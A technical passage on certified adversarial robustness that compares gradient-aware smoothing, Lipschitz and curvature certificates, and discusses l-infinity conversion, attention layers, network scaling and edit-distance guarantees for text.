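The 51% gain at zero gradient shrinks for confident predictions. With p = 0.99, a zero gradient increases the radius only from 2.33 to 2.58. Levine and colleagues explain that knowing the gradient helps so little because, even when it is zero, the wrong answers may lie in just two regions on opposite sides of the input instead of evenly around it. The attacker then still finds half of them in one direction.

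They also proved that no larger radius follows from p and G alone, because the classifier could be the slab classifier. They call this a fundamental negative result. Improving the certificate requires further measurements of the classifier.

Measuring the gradient is the practical obstacle. The radius decreases as G grows, so a valid certificate needs an upper bound on G. (The paper says "lower bound" here, which must be a slip.) Averaging the base network's gradients doesn't work reliably, because a very steep step could make the average slope large even though few samples land on it. Levine and colleagues instead draw pairs of independent noise vectors, multiply their dot product by the two outputs of f, and average the results to estimate the squared gradient norm.

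The number of samples this estimator needs grows in proportion to the number of inputs. In one test, Levine and colleagues used 100 million samples per input for MNIST digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 63 times as many inputs as these digits, and a 224 × 224 ImageNet image has 3,072 times as many. According to Levine and colleagues, the sample count for Mohapatra and colleagues' estimator grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, so it would increase by factors of about 8 for CIFAR-10 and 55 for ImageNet.

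Levine and colleagues also designed Gaussian dipole smoothing, a variant that gives a similar certificate but whose sampling cost does not depend explicitly on the number of inputs. They describe its improvement on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as marginal.

The gradient helps more when the attacker can't move in every direction. Mohapatra and colleagues show that the certified region extends least in the direction opposite the gradient. The l2 radius depends only on that direction, but an attacker who may alter only one colour channel usually can't move straight along it. The paper reports significant improvements for this case and for l1 perturbations, and smaller ones for general l2 perturbations.

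They also prove that all the derivatives of p at a single input together determine p everywhere. In principle, a certifier could use ever higher derivatives to find the exact region where p stays above one half. But each derivative would need its own estimate from samples, and even the first takes a discouraging amount of computation. For l2 certificates, ordinary smoothing with more samples seems a better use of computing time.

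### From l2 to l-infinity

The usual l-infinity budget for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. An attacker who changes all 3,072 input values by that amount moves the image an l2 distance of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. The curvature results on CIFAR-10 are for l2 radii such as 36/255, or about 0.14, so an l2 certificate would need a radius about twelve times as large to cover every perturbation within the l-infinity budget.

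The difficulty of certifying a radius grows faster than the radius itself. Increasing the radius r from 0.14 to 1.74 multiplies the slope term Gr by about 12 and the curvature term ½Kr² by about 150. With K = 2, curvature can reduce the margin by at most 0.02 at the smaller radius and 3.0 at the larger one.

Using the l-infinity version of the formula doesn't help if K comes from an l2 bound. Converting the bound multiplies K by up to 3,072 and replaces the squared distance 1.74² with (8/255)², so the curvature term stays the same. A direct l-infinity bound could be smaller only if the network's curvature is low along the diagonals of the box.

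Lipschitz and smoothing certificates need the same conversion. The largest CIFAR-10 radius in the records table, 108/255, is about 0.42, a quarter of the distance needed. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, an l2 radius of 1 guarantees an l-infinity radius of only 0.66/255. Mohapatra and colleagues cite several proofs that smoothing certificates based only on p can't do much better. For a classifier that stays accurate, the largest l-infinity radius these certificates can guarantee shrinks as one over the square root of the input dimension.

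For l-infinity perturbations, linear or interval bounds with a training method built around them make more sense. If no proof is needed, adversarial training covers the full perturbation budget. Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, from a network trained on 300 million generated images.

### Attention layers

Most language models and many image models use attention. An attention layer computes a new vector for each token (a piece of text or an image patch) as a weighted average over all tokens. The weights come from dot products between tokens, which softmax turns into positive numbers that sum to one.

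Standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant because, as Brau and colleagues explain, the layer multiplies its inputs by each other. Softmax is not the cause, since it has a Lipschitz constant of its own. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that this constant is exactly ½, correcting earlier work that gave 1.

Two tokens are enough to show it. Let them be single numbers s and t, and set all the layer's weights to 1. The output for the first token is

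s + (t − s) · sigmoid(st − s²).

At s = 0, its slope with respect to s is ½ + t²/4. This is 25.5 for t = 10 and 2,500.5 for t = 100, so no single L works for all inputs.

A function can have a global curvature constant K without having a global Lipschitz constant L. For example, x² has no global L, but its K is 2. A finite K lets the slope grow at most in proportion to the distance travelled. The slope of attention grows with the square of t, so standard attention has no global curvature bound either.

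Inputs to a real network are bounded, so a local bound is possible in principle, but the certifier would have to bound the size of every token and every product of tokens at every layer, throughout a ball around the input. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token, makes this harder because its slope grows without limit as the variation within a token approaches zero.

Some transformer designs replace dot products with operations that do have a Lipschitz constant. One uses the negative squared distance between tokens, but its bound worsens as the sequence gets longer. Another, LipsFormer, replaces every transformer component with a Lipschitz version. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and consider these designs more useful for stable training than for certification.

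### Depth and width

*LipNeXt* reaches billions of parameters by not using attention. It combines information from different parts of the image by shifting some of the channels one pixel in each direction, which preserves lengths exactly.

Its scaling experiments are more encouraging for curvature certificates than its choice of activation is. The experiments measured certified accuracy at radius 1 on 400 ImageNet classes. At a depth of 32 layers, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. At a width of 2,048, increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%. With about a billion parameters in total, an 8-layer network reached 28.6%, just 1.4 points less than the best network, which had 32 layers.

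For 1-Lipschitz layers, the curvature bound K from the composition rule grows with depth but not with width. A wide, shallow network of such layers with smooth activations could therefore get much of the benefit of scale and still have a usable bound. These experiments used absolute-value activations, which aren't smooth, so they don't show how much accuracy a smooth network of this shape would lose.

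### Changes that are not small distances

Every certificate so far assumes that harmless changes are short moves in the input space, but many are not. Shifting a photograph by one pixel can alter most of its pixel values, and an l2 ball large enough to include the shifted image would also include images of other things.

Another problem with text is that it is discrete. A language model represents each word or word fragment as a vector, so one can calculate a gradient with respect to that vector. But replacing a word moves the input to a different vector some distance away, and the points in between don't correspond to any text. A curvature certificate for a small ball around the original vector may therefore not cover any alternative wording.

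A Lipschitz certificate is easier to adapt to text than a curvature certificate because it needs only a distance between inputs, while a curvature certificate also needs a gradient. Brau and colleagues describe a method by Elias Abad Rocamora and coauthors that bounds how much each layer's output can change per edit. The method measures edits with an extension of Levenshtein distance, which is the minimum number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. One forward pass then gives a number of edits within which the prediction is certified not to change.

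A guarantee based on edit distance suits misspellings and small insertions better than rewording. A paraphrase can replace most of a sentence's words and keep its meaning, while one edit that adds "not" can reverse it. A guarantee against rewording would need either a distance that reflects meaning or an explicit list of allowed substitutions to check.

### Conditions that favour curvature

A curvature certificate is most useful for a smooth network that someone can train for the purpose, when the threat is a small l2 perturbation and the local slope is well below the global Lipschitz constant. In terms of the Lipschitz radius R = F/L, the break-even condition is

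K ≤ 2(L − G)/R.

Suppose every layer is a tanh layer whose weight matrix has norm 1, and the last layer gives the margin a Lipschitz constant of √2. Each layer then adds at most about 1.09 to K. The table shows how many layers the network can have before this simple bound on K exceeds the break-even value.

| Local slope G | Lipschitz radius R | Break-even K | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of L | 36/255 | 10.0 | 9 |
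| Half of L | 108/255 | 3.3 | 3 |
| 90% of L | 36/255 | 2.0 | 1 |

Tripling the radius cuts the permitted depth to a third. A slope close to its limit leaves almost no room for curvature. Local or anchored bounds would allow more layers.

Curvature bounds also suit small control networks, because input splitting is feasible for them. Curvature bounds are worth considering when someone needs the nearest adversarial example itself or a proof that an attack exists, because a Lipschitz constant alone provides neither.

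For a smooth network with a known Lipschitz constant L, combining L with the curvature bound K gives a certificate at least as good as the one from either alone, so there is little reason to choose between them in advance.
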